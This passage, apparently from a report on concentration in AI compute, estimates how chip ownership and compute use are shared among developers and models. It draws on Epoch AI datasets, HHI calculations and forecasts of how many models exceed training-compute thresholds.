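The dataset counts only chips sold since 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other makers. Leaving out older chips hardly affects the shares at the end of 2025, but it makes the March 2024 starting point less reliable. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026 add up to only about 2.5 million H100e worldwide at the end of March 2024. If the five companies also had 100,000 H100e of uncounted older chips, their share at that date would have been above 64% instead of 63%. Google had been using TPUs for years by then, so the estimated rise of 8 points is probably somewhat too large, although the dataset also leaves out other owners' older chips. Epoch AI begins the series in 2024 because the totals are unstable with less than a year of TPU data.

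Custom chips account for part of the rise in the five companies' combined share. TPUs made up about 13% of the counted stock in early 2024 and nearly 20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google, whereas the five companies own only about 60% of Nvidia compute, so the growing weight of TPUs alone adds two or three percentage points to the combined share. The rest of the rise depends largely on estimates of each company's share of Nvidia compute, which are weak for the early years. Epoch AI has few estimates for 2023 and mostly applies the 2024 shares to that year with wider uncertainty ranges, so the dataset would miss most changes in Nvidia's customer mix between those years.

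Epoch AI does not remove retired chips either, but this has little effect because sales have grown so fast. If owners had scrapped every chip sold before April 2024, the five companies' share at the end of 2025 would be about 72% instead of 71%.

The "China" category doesn't show how compute is divided among Chinese developers, because Epoch AI assigns all Huawei AI chips, along with the Nvidia and AMD chips sold officially in China, to Chinese customers as a group. The group's share of just over 5% also leaves out chips smuggled into China despite US export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise China's share to between 6.5 and 13%. The five hyperscalers' share would stay the same, because Epoch AI assumes the smuggled chips came from the "Other" category.

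Attributing all TPUs to Google was reasonable through 2025, when Google only rented them out, but it no longer is. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips through Broadcom, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10 to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says these shipments are ramping up, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund such projects, and closed the first $35 billion in June for a one-gigawatt Anthropic deployment. Epoch AI describes the ownership of the related data center project as complicated, so the legal owner of the chips may be neither Google nor Anthropic.

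One gigawatt is about 600,000 TPUv7 chips, or 1.4 million H100 equivalents. If these were the only chips added to the stock at the end of 2025, the five companies would hold 73% of the stock under the old rule and 67% if the chips belonged to Anthropic or its investors. That difference is almost as large as the rise in their share since early 2024.

### Chips sold and chips running

Chipmakers book revenue when they deliver, often to a company that assembles servers, and the buyer may need months to install the hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take one quarter to come online, or about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took around three months, and by late in the year this had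 fallen to "within weeks". But chipmakers may book a sale some time before a cloud company receives the hardware, so a lag of only a few weeks is probably too short for the industry.

Dividing an owner's running chips by all chips sold understates its share, because chips take time to start running after they are sold. This delay alone would not distort ownership shares much if it were the same for every owner. SpaceXAI's 550,000 H100e come mainly from data centers in operation. They are 2.8% of sold compute, but 3.4% of running compute with a one-quarter lag and 4.6% with a two-quarter lag. For CoreWeave, Epoch AI corrects the mismatch by adding an estimated 79,000 chips that the company had bought but not yet switched on. The mismatch is larger for estimates of what developers use, since those also count running chips.

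### Counting data centers one by one

A census of sites avoids the problem of allocating sales because researchers look for the chips themselves. Epoch AI finds sites for its data center explorer through news reports and satellite images, then uses permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's compute (*Methodology*). By September 2026, the explorer covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute across 86 sites (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Epoch AI's separate database of more than 500 GPU clusters, which Pilz and others used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers an estimated 10 to 20%. That database under-represents Chinese clusters, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions.

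A chip census with low coverage can make ownership look far more concentrated than it is. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks 460,904 Hopper chips in operation. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 has 200,000 of them, or 43% of the tracked total, which alone contributes almost 1,900 points to the HHI. Nvidia has sold about 4 million Hoppers outside China, so the actual share is about 5%, which contributes only 25 points. A huge site like Colossus 1 is much easier to find than thousands of chips spread across a cloud company's ordinary data centers. A census also cannot measure a trend in concentration unless its coverage stays constant, because each newly discovered site looks like an entry.

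When more than one company could claim the same chips, Air Street lists them under the operator and does not count them again under the tenant, so a cluster that Oracle runs for OpenAI appears once. Otherwise, the 510,000 H100e at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, would count towards both companies and inflate the total. A separate chart shows, in gigawatts, the computing power that developers have contracted.

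The index separates chips in operation from those that owners are installing or have only announced. For systems that combine Blackwell chips with Nvidia's Grace processors, it lists about 100,000 in operation, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million announced. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, which plans to have up to 600,000, would hold the largest share of the combined total, about 29%. An analyst who counted announcements would record HUMAIN as a major new entrant, and later as an exit if the project fell through.

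Site records can show both a data center's owner and its user, which sales data cannot, but the records need to date both. Epoch AI's table of record-breaking data centers lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, although Anthropic agreed to rent the site only in 2026. Calculating past shares from that column would assign the compute to Anthropic almost two years too early.

### What ownership says about developers

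The large owners of AI chips overlap only partly with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic use a great deal of compute but owned almost none of it in 2025, while Oracle mainly rents its AI chips to others. The 71% figure therefore measures concentration among compute suppliers as much as among model developers.

Ownership data also misses most entry and exit by developers. A developer that rents its chips does not appear in the data when it starts up or shuts down. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 left SpaceXAI's ownership share unchanged. But Anthropic's purchase of TPUs lowers ownership concentration even if Anthropic would otherwise have rented the same chips from Google for the same work.

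A parent company's chip holdings are also an unreliable measure of its lab's compute. Google's total overstates what Google DeepMind has, while Meta's total can be too high or too low, because Meta uses many of its chips for advertising and also rents compute from Google and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI points out.

Ownership data are more useful for predicting where a failed developer's compute would go, because the owner of rented chips decides who uses them next. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. If Anthropic failed, Google could reassign those chips to Google DeepMind, whereas Oracle would have to find other customers for any chips OpenAI gave up.

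## How much compute each AI developer uses

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users dataset, launched in September 2026, estimates how many chips each of five developers has available in working data centers, including chips the developer rents, owns or gets from a parent company. Epoch AI does not model how many sit idle.

| Developer | End of 2024, thousand H100e (90% interval) | End of 2025, thousand H100e (90% interval) | Share of the five, 2024 | Share of the five, 2025 |
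|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 26% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 29% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 14% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) | 17% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 615 (551–700) | 14% | 10% |
| Total of medians | 1,466 | 6,127 | 100% | 100% |

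The five figures rest on very different evidence, from a company's own disclosure to little more than an informed guess.

### OpenAI and Anthropic: electric power and cloud bills

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its capacity over time, reporting 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rents on long contracts and keeps its old chips as it adds new ones, so each year's additions should roughly match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, OpenAI's estimated compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 while its power capacity roughly tripled.

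The main uncertainty is whether the gigawatts refer only to IT power, meaning the power drawn by the computing equipment. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they do. If they also include cooling and other overheads, the true IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Rounding adds an error of up to 50 megawatts either way, which is 3% of the 2025 figure and 8% of the 2024 figure.

OpenAI's reported cloud bills provide a check on the estimates based on power. The 2025 bill was $16.3 billion, which implies 1.64 million H100e given rental prices at the time, close to the power estimate. The 2024 bill was $6.8 billion, which implies 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power estimate. Epoch AI prefers the power estimates because they need fewer assumptions. Based on the bills, OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025, compared with 4.5-fold based on power.

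Anthropic has published no such series, so Epoch AI's 2025 estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. The estimate allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts because OpenAI had an interest in the comparison, which it used to present its lead to investors (Tae Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips draw about half of the power, which gives an average of 865 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying that by 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%.

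Anthropic looks smaller relative to OpenAI in press reports of 2025 cloud spending than in a rival's memo, which one would expect to understate its size. The reports put Anthropic's cloud bill at $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo puts its power at about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that Anthropic's growth came late in the year or that its custom chips are cheaper. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing supports the first. Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance* (2026) reports that the draft put compute and infrastructure spending at $7.3 billion in 2025, with only $2.3 billion of that in the first half. Anthropic therefore spent more than twice as much in the second half, so its fleet in December was much larger than the full-year bill suggests.

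Known data centers also suggest a minimum for Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi with another 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic too, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs. A total of about one million H100e is therefore plausible even without relying on the memo.

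For 2024, Epoch AI has only Anthropic's spending data. It fits a growth curve to the annual totals to estimate a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. Dividing that by an assumed $1.95 per H100e-hour and the 8,760 hours in a year gives 209,000 H100e. The half-year figures in the prospectus imply a lower rate of about $3.1 billion a year, or roughly 180,000 H100e. This lower estimate is well within the interval, but it would make Anthropic's growth in 2025 even faster than the medians show.

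### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI: shares of a parent's fleet

For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the chips that Google owns and removes those not yet running:

4.98 million owned × 69% running = 3.42 million

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its machine learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half counts as DeepMind's, because Google Cloud sells Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, to businesses. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, which is 46% of the total, or 1.58 million H100e.

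Both percentages are inferred rather than disclosed. The 35% comes from comparing Google with its rivals. Google seems to sell less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI, so Gemini's business customers probably needed fewer than a million H100e. The 57% is based partly on Alphabet's accounts, which list $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" for 2025, mostly shared AI research. OpenAI spent more on research and development that year, about $19 billion, but Google pays less for compute. However, Google also needs compute for search, advertising, maps and driverless cars. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributed about 40% of all Google's compute to DeepMind's training alone, which Epoch AI finds hard to reconcile with the even split between the cloud business and everything else.

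The 2024 figure for DeepMind is less reliable. Google gave no cloud split for that year, so Epoch AI applies a DeepMind share of 25 to 76% to an operating fleet of about 960,000 H100e. Epoch AI calls this "a fairly unprincipled guess". The guess matters because DeepMind has the largest median for that year.

The estimate for Meta works the same way. Meta had about 1.72 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assigns about half to Meta Superintelligence Labs, plus around 90,000 that Meta may have rented. The other half mainly runs recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Early in 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. This does not cap the lab's share of AI compute at half, because capital spending also covers things other than AI. If 70% of the spending went to AI and 51% went to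 the core business, including everything outside AI, recommender systems would account for only 30% of the AI spending. The 2024 estimate rests on one firm figure, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips that Meta said it would use to train frontier models.

SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has published chip counts for its Memphis data centers. These come to about 276,000 H100e for Colossus 1 and 278,000 for the first phase of Colossus 2. It is uncertain how much compute SpaceXAI rented elsewhere and whether part of Colossus 2's second phase was running by 31 December 2025, which Epoch AI thinks is about one-third likely. The method documentation gives a median of 635,000 H100e, compared with 615,000 in the launch table. Using the higher figure would lower the HHI by 8 points.

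### The index for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI publishes no HHI for these developers, but its medians are enough to calculate one. The calculation for the end of 2025 is

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,219

and the same sum for the end of 2024 gives 2,195. Both are equivalent to about 4.5 equal developers, and both are close to the floor of 2,000 for any list of five.

Every developer's share changed, even though the index stayed nearly constant. Anthropic gained about 5 points, and SpaceXAI lost about 4 despite tripling its compute. The instability index is roughly 15 points, so about 7 points of share shifted among the five developers, although no developer's compute fell.

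### How much of this survives the error bars

A change of 24 points is far too small to establish with these data. DeepMind's interval for 2024 is wide enough by itself to move that year's index between about 2,150 and 2,700. The middle rows show that the direction of the change is uncertain even if the same error persists in both years. Errors might persist, and so cancel between years, because Epoch AI carried its 2025 view of DeepMind's share back to 2024.

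| Assumption | HHI, end of 2024 | HHI, end of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medians | 2,195 | 2,219 | +24 |
| DeepMind at the bottom of its interval in both years | 2,149 | 2,219 | +70 |
| DeepMind at the top of its interval in both years | 2,702 | 2,449 | −253 |
| OpenAI estimated from its cloud bills | 2,301 | 2,200 | −101 |

The last row is more worrying. Even for OpenAI, where the data are best, switching from one reasonable method to another turns a small rise into a larger fall.

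Calculating the index from medians also tends to understate it. Random errors in the shares usually make the true distribution less equal than the estimated one, and the index is higher when shares are less equal because it squares them. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the expected index is about 90 points above the median-based figure for 2025 and about 150 above it for 2024, when the intervals were wider. This correction alone would turn the small rise into a small fall. The estimates therefore support an index for these five developers in the low or middle 2,000s in both years, with no detectable trend.

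By the median estimates, OpenAI overtook DeepMind during 2025, but this ranking is uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI was really ahead at the end of 2025, and about the same chance that DeepMind was ahead a year earlier. The evidence for a change of leader is therefore very weak. Epoch AI says only that OpenAI may have had a narrow lead.

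Some rankings are more certain than the intervals suggest. Anthropic's interval overlaps OpenAI's, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind, because evidence about the gap, such as OpenAI's larger bills and fundraising, does not depend on how many chips either company had. SpaceXAI was probably fifth in 2025. The bottom three in 2024 are too close to rank.

### Their share of the world's compute

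If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock had tripled over the year. On these figures, the five developers' combined share of the world's compute rose from about 27% to 38% during 2025. Four of them expanded their compute faster than the world did. SpaceXAI's share of the world's compute held steady at just under 4%, although its share of the five developers' total fell from 14% to 10%.

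When their shares are measured against the world total, the five developers contributed about 165 points to the HHI in 2024 and 325 in 2025, almost double, while the HHI among the five alone barely changed. Even the 2025 figure is low compared with the world HHI for ownership of AI chips, which is about 1,300. The HHI for chip use would come close to that only if some unlisted user were very large.

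Josh You, who wrote the May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, had estimated similar shares before the dataset existed. His estimates put OpenAI at 10 to 15% of operating world compute, OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15 to 20%, and the three developers outside Google and Meta at 20 to 30%. Adding roughly 15% for DeepMind and Meta's lab put the five developers' combined share at probably under half. The September medians also put it under half, but only narrowly if chips take two quarters to install. That longer delay lowers the world total to about 12 million, which would make the five developers' 6.1 million a 51% share. But it also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running, and allowing for this lowers the share to around 47%.

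The evidence for a rise in the combined share is stronger than for any change in the HHI, but it also depends on the 2024 guesses. If DeepMind and Meta's lab were both at the top of their 2024 intervals, the five developers already held 38% that year and their share did not rise. OpenAI and Anthropic are more informative because their figures do not depend on how a parent company allocates its compute. Their joint share rose from about 11% to 18%, or from 13% to 18% if OpenAI's compute is estimated from its cloud bills instead of its power capacity.

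### Models that cloud companies serve

Epoch AI's totals include the chips that cloud partners use to serve Anthropic's models but exclude, as far as possible, the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's. Rough estimates of both amounts show how the totals would change if the same rule applied to both developers.

Estimates of how much compute cloud partners use to serve a developer's models are uncertain. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's chips for OpenAI models could equal up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, and its May analysis allowed 50% as an upper bound. For Anthropic, it starts from a reported $360 million that Anthropic paid its cloud partners as their share of 2025 revenue. If partners keep 20 to 40% of what they sell, those sales were around $1 billion, or about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue from serving models. Since most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training,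 the partners' chips were about 10% of the total.

| Rule for partner-run models | OpenAI, million H100e | Anthropic, million H100e | OpenAI's lead | HHI of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's (Anthropic's in, OpenAI's out) | 1.74 | 1.19 | 1.5 times | 2,219 |
| Both out | 1.74 | 1.07 | 1.6 times | 2,233 |
| Both in, with 25% added for OpenAI | 2.18 | 1.19 | 1.8 times | 2,331 |

Epoch AI's rule gives the smallest gap between the two companies, but the best rule depends on the question. To judge who can build the next model, it makes more sense to leave both out, because a developer probably can't move a partner's chips to research. Both should be counted when the question is whose models use the world's hardware.

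Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the clouds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Those sales may account for a smaller share of its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in that period, down from as much as 44% a year earlier. If sales through the three clouds took half of the spending on serving customers, they accounted for at most 13 or 14% of all compute spending.

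How developers divide compute between research and serving users also affects concentration. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, while OpenAI split its spending about evenly. Applying these shares to each company's fleet at the end of the year gives OpenAI about 870,000 H100e for research and Anthropic about 720,000. OpenAI therefore has 1.2 times as much research compute as Anthropic, compared with 1.5 times as much compute overall. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the year's spending split matches how the chips were used in December, but it is plausible that OpenAI uses a smaller share of its compute for research, since it has so many free users.

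### Recommender systems and the parent's fleet

Epoch AI's choice to leave out recommender systems affects the results most, because it removes more than half of Google's running chips and nearly half of Meta's. Google's excluded chips also include those it rents to customers. If all the chips Google and Meta run were counted, the HHI would be about 2,730 at the end of 2024 and 2,580 at the end of 2025, and Google would lead with around 40% in both years. The five developers would hold 54% of the world's running compute instead of 38%, but the 54% is too high because it counts the chips Google rents to Anthropic twice.

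A lab's actual allocation of chips describes present AI development better than its parent company's total holdings, because the parent's other chips have profitable uses. Google has contracts with cloud customers, and Meta credits its recommender systems with much of the growth of an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. SemiAnalysis thinks that adding compute to those systems still pays well. The parent's total may be a reasonable starting point for an analyst worried about what Google could do in an emergency, since a parent could move chips from advertising to its AI lab. Meta's turn towards frontier AI in 2025 shows that priorities can shift quickly. The boundary between AI development and other uses is also blurry, because Meta's recommender systems are large transformers, the type of model behind chatbots.

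### The developers who are not on the list

The most obvious omissions from Epoch AI's list are the Chinese labs, Microsoft and Amazon. You said in May that the scale of Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI efforts was unknown and could be quite large.

China's total compute is better studied than any single Chinese lab's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100e from the demand for AI services, and a colleague's count of chips, including smuggled ones and rented foreign capacity, came to 2.7 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the demand estimate is sensitive to an assumption about utilization. It divides a minimum of about 558,000 H100e by an assumed 20% utilization of the whole fleet, and the article's range of 10 to 30% utilization gives totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

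That total includes compute for surveillance and recommendation and covers every company in the country, and some of the best-known labs have only a very small share of it. MiniMax's listing documents, as summarised by Epoch AI, show about $180 million of compute spending in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's show $192 million in six months. At those rates, Anthropic spent roughly 28 times as much as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai. Six leading Chinese firms together earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, but revenue is a poor guide to the compute of a company that also runs a large cloud or social network.

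Omitting even modest-sized developers can change the HHI substantially. If Microsoft, Amazon and one Chinese company had each used 300,000 H100e for general AI models at the end of 2025, about half of SpaceXAI's compute, the HHI would fall from 2,219 to about 1,740, below the US threshold of 1,800 for a "highly concentrated" market. With 615,000 each, it would be about 1,490. No published figures confirm or rule out either case, so whether AI developers count as highly concentrated depends on which ones are included. The combined share of world compute does not have this problem, because including more developers can only raise it.

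### Spending since the end of 2025

The dataset ends in December 2025, so the best evidence for 2026 is spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year combined and up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter spending equals an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, about 80% of that figure, whereas its full-year spending in 2025 was 45% of OpenAI's. The 80% is probably too high, because OpenAI was likely spending above its yearly average by the third quarter.

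OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending is growing faster than the amount of compute sold each quarter, which has risen about 2.5-fold a year. Their share of the world's compute has probably kept rising, unless the prices they pay have risen too quickly. A 20% annual increase in what OpenAI pays per H100e would cancel out the faster growth in its spending, as would a 60% annual increase for Anthropic.

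Compute prices rose in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, reported that spot prices had risen at least 40% since February and that Google was paying about twice the spot price to rent chips from SpaceX. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute to meet demand in the third quarter, at a much higher cost than its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*. If it spent all of that in the quarter, at double the usual price, the $10 billion bought what $7.5 billion would otherwise have bought. But Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its average cost rose less than the spot price.

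Anthropic's prospectus doesn't establish how much compute the company uses, because it gives neither gigawatts nor the split between chip types. At $1.30 per H100e-hour, around the price of a long contract in 2025, $10 billion a quarter would pay for about 3.5 million H100e. At the roughly $4.50 implied by Google's deal with SpaceX, it would pay for one million, fewer than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The true figure must lie well inside that range, but public information isn't enough to narrow it much further.

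Measuring compute in H100e, which is based on 8-bit compute, adds another uncertainty. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips evidently serve models better than would be expected from their peak speed. A developer that bought most of its chips recently, as fast-growing developers tend to have done, therefore has a larger share of serving capacity than of H100e.

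## How many models and developers pass a compute threshold

Analysts can also measure concentration by counting the models above a training compute threshold, or the developers of those models. This requires less data than the HHI because they only need to know whether each model exceeds the threshold. But every developer above the threshold counts equally, so the count determines only the lowest possible HHI. Twelve developers have an HHI of 833 if their shares are equal, but it could be 5,000 if they are not.

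### Fixed and relative thresholds

The EU AI Act uses a fixed threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule from the end of the Biden administration, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A relative threshold is a fraction, usually a tenth, of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold is soon far below the frontier. The total number of models above it can't fall, because a model's training compute doesn't change after training ends, and the number added each year nearly always grows. A threshold set relative to the largest training run rises as that run gets larger, so the number of models above it can rise, stay level or fall.

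Suppose developers P, Q and R each multiply the compute of their largest run by five every year, while S stops scaling after the first year and T enters in the second. The table gives each developer's largest run in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Q | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| R | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| T | – | 1.2 | 6 |
| Developers above 10²⁵ | 4 | 5 | 5 |
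| A tenth of the largest run | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Developers above a tenth of the largest run | 4 | 3 | 3 |

S stays in the fixed count permanently, even if it closes, and adding T makes the field look larger. The relative count drops S in the second year and never includes T. If the largest run grows by a factor g each year, a developer that stops scaling when its own run is a fraction r of the largest leaves the relative count after ln(10r)/ln(g) years. With fivefold annual growth, that is about 17 months for a former leader and 10 months for S, which stopped at 40%.

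Real counts have diverged in the same way. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's database of notable models, meaning models that were state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP rose from 9 to 54, while the number of new models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run fell from 19 to 11.

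Kumar and Manning point out that whether a regulator should use an absolute or a relative compute threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. For measuring concentration, the relative threshold is usually more informative because it tracks which developers are keeping up with the leader. Its weakness is that the whole count depends on the size of the largest run.

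### Two forecasts of the number of models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on six inputs. Three of them determine the compute of the largest training run each year: the cost of its computing cluster, the computing speed per dollar of hardware, and the length of the run. The other three are the number of notable models per year, the number of those that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of training compute among models below the largest. Epoch AI adjusts that distribution to match the assumed number of models above that tenth, randomly samples each year's models from it, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

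In the median year since 2010, three models came within a tenth of the largest run's training compute. That number has grown about 11% a year, a trend Epoch AI calls weak, while the number of all notable models has grown 18 to 20% a year. On the median forecast, models near the frontier would make up about 7% of notable models in 2030, down from 11% in 2025.

| Scenario | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
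|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Those within a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can be a misleading measure of concentration. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off and only one or two developers keep paying for the largest training runs, yet the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP still rises about sixfold in three years.

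Kumar and Manning start from total compute instead. They project that AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models by size in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest. By the end of 2028 they expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with a median of 81. Their median projection for the number of models that pass 10²⁵ each year rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

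For models within a tenth of the largest run, their median is flat, at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. This flatness follows almost entirely from an assumption about the largest model's share of all training compute, which is in effect a CR1 for models. Call the share m. If sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a tenth of the largest and the largest, the average model in that range is 0.39 times the size of the largest. The number of models that can share 90% of the compute is then

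N ≈ 0.9 / (0.39 × m)

Growth in total compute doesn't affect N, because total compute cancels out. Kumar and Manning draw m from the same distribution every year, centred on about 16%, which gives an N of about 15.

Kumar and Manning treat m, the largest model's share of all training compute, as a sign of concentration. If the share is 50%, at most two developers can train at that scale, while at 5% up to twenty can. The actual share was 46% in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the largest model, 15% in 2022 and about 10% in 2024. The formula gives 5 models for the 2020 share and 23 for the 2024 share. Kumar and Manning weighted their forecast towards low shares because they expected more newcomers like xAI, Inflection and Mistral. The forecast assumes broad entry, so it can't be used as evidence for it.

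Both studies tested their methods on past data. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals contain every observed count for 2020 to 2023, but this is weak support because they fitted the model to data from those same years. Epoch AI ran a stricter test, using only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, and its average error was 5 across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5.

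### The forecasts against the counts known in late 2026

| | Epoch AI's median | Kumar and Manning's median (90% interval) | Known from published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵, end of 2025 | – | 45 (32–64) | 33 by mid-2025 |
| Above 10²⁶, end of 2025 | 10 | 7 (3–11) | 3 |
| Above 10²⁶, end of 2026 | about 30 | 24 (12–38) | 3 |

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but at the end of November 2026 the list still included no models after mid-2025. Twelve of the 33 were announced in the first half of 2025. Another twelve in the second half would have brought the total to 45, which is Kumar and Manning's median.

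Three models are known to be above 10²⁶ FLOP, well short of both medians. They are xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Part of the shortfall may be real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find better training recipes before committing to a huge run. Grok 4, despite its size, did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. But much of the shortfall probably comes from missing data. A speculative post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That would fit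 Kumar and Manning's forecast of zero to five models above 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. It would also mean that the largest run had grown much more slowly than fivefold a year since Grok 4 in July 2025. Fivefold growth would have taken it to about 5 × 10²⁷.

The forecasts for 10²⁶ cannot yet be confirmed or rejected, because the count of three is a lower bound on the true number and nobody has published a good upper bound.

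### From 33 models to 12 developers

The number of models can grow without the number of developers growing, because one developer can train many. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* cites a SemiAnalysis review that found 857 models from nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could complete more than 20 runs of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each in a month. At that rate, its owner alone could pass the EU threshold over 200 times a year.

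Shares of models are also a poor proxy for shares of compute. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable models in 2025, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba. Treating each developer's share of these models as a market share gives an HHI of about 900, far below the 2,219 for the compute of Epoch AI's five developers. The figure is lower because the list covers more organisations and counts a small university model the same as GPT-5.

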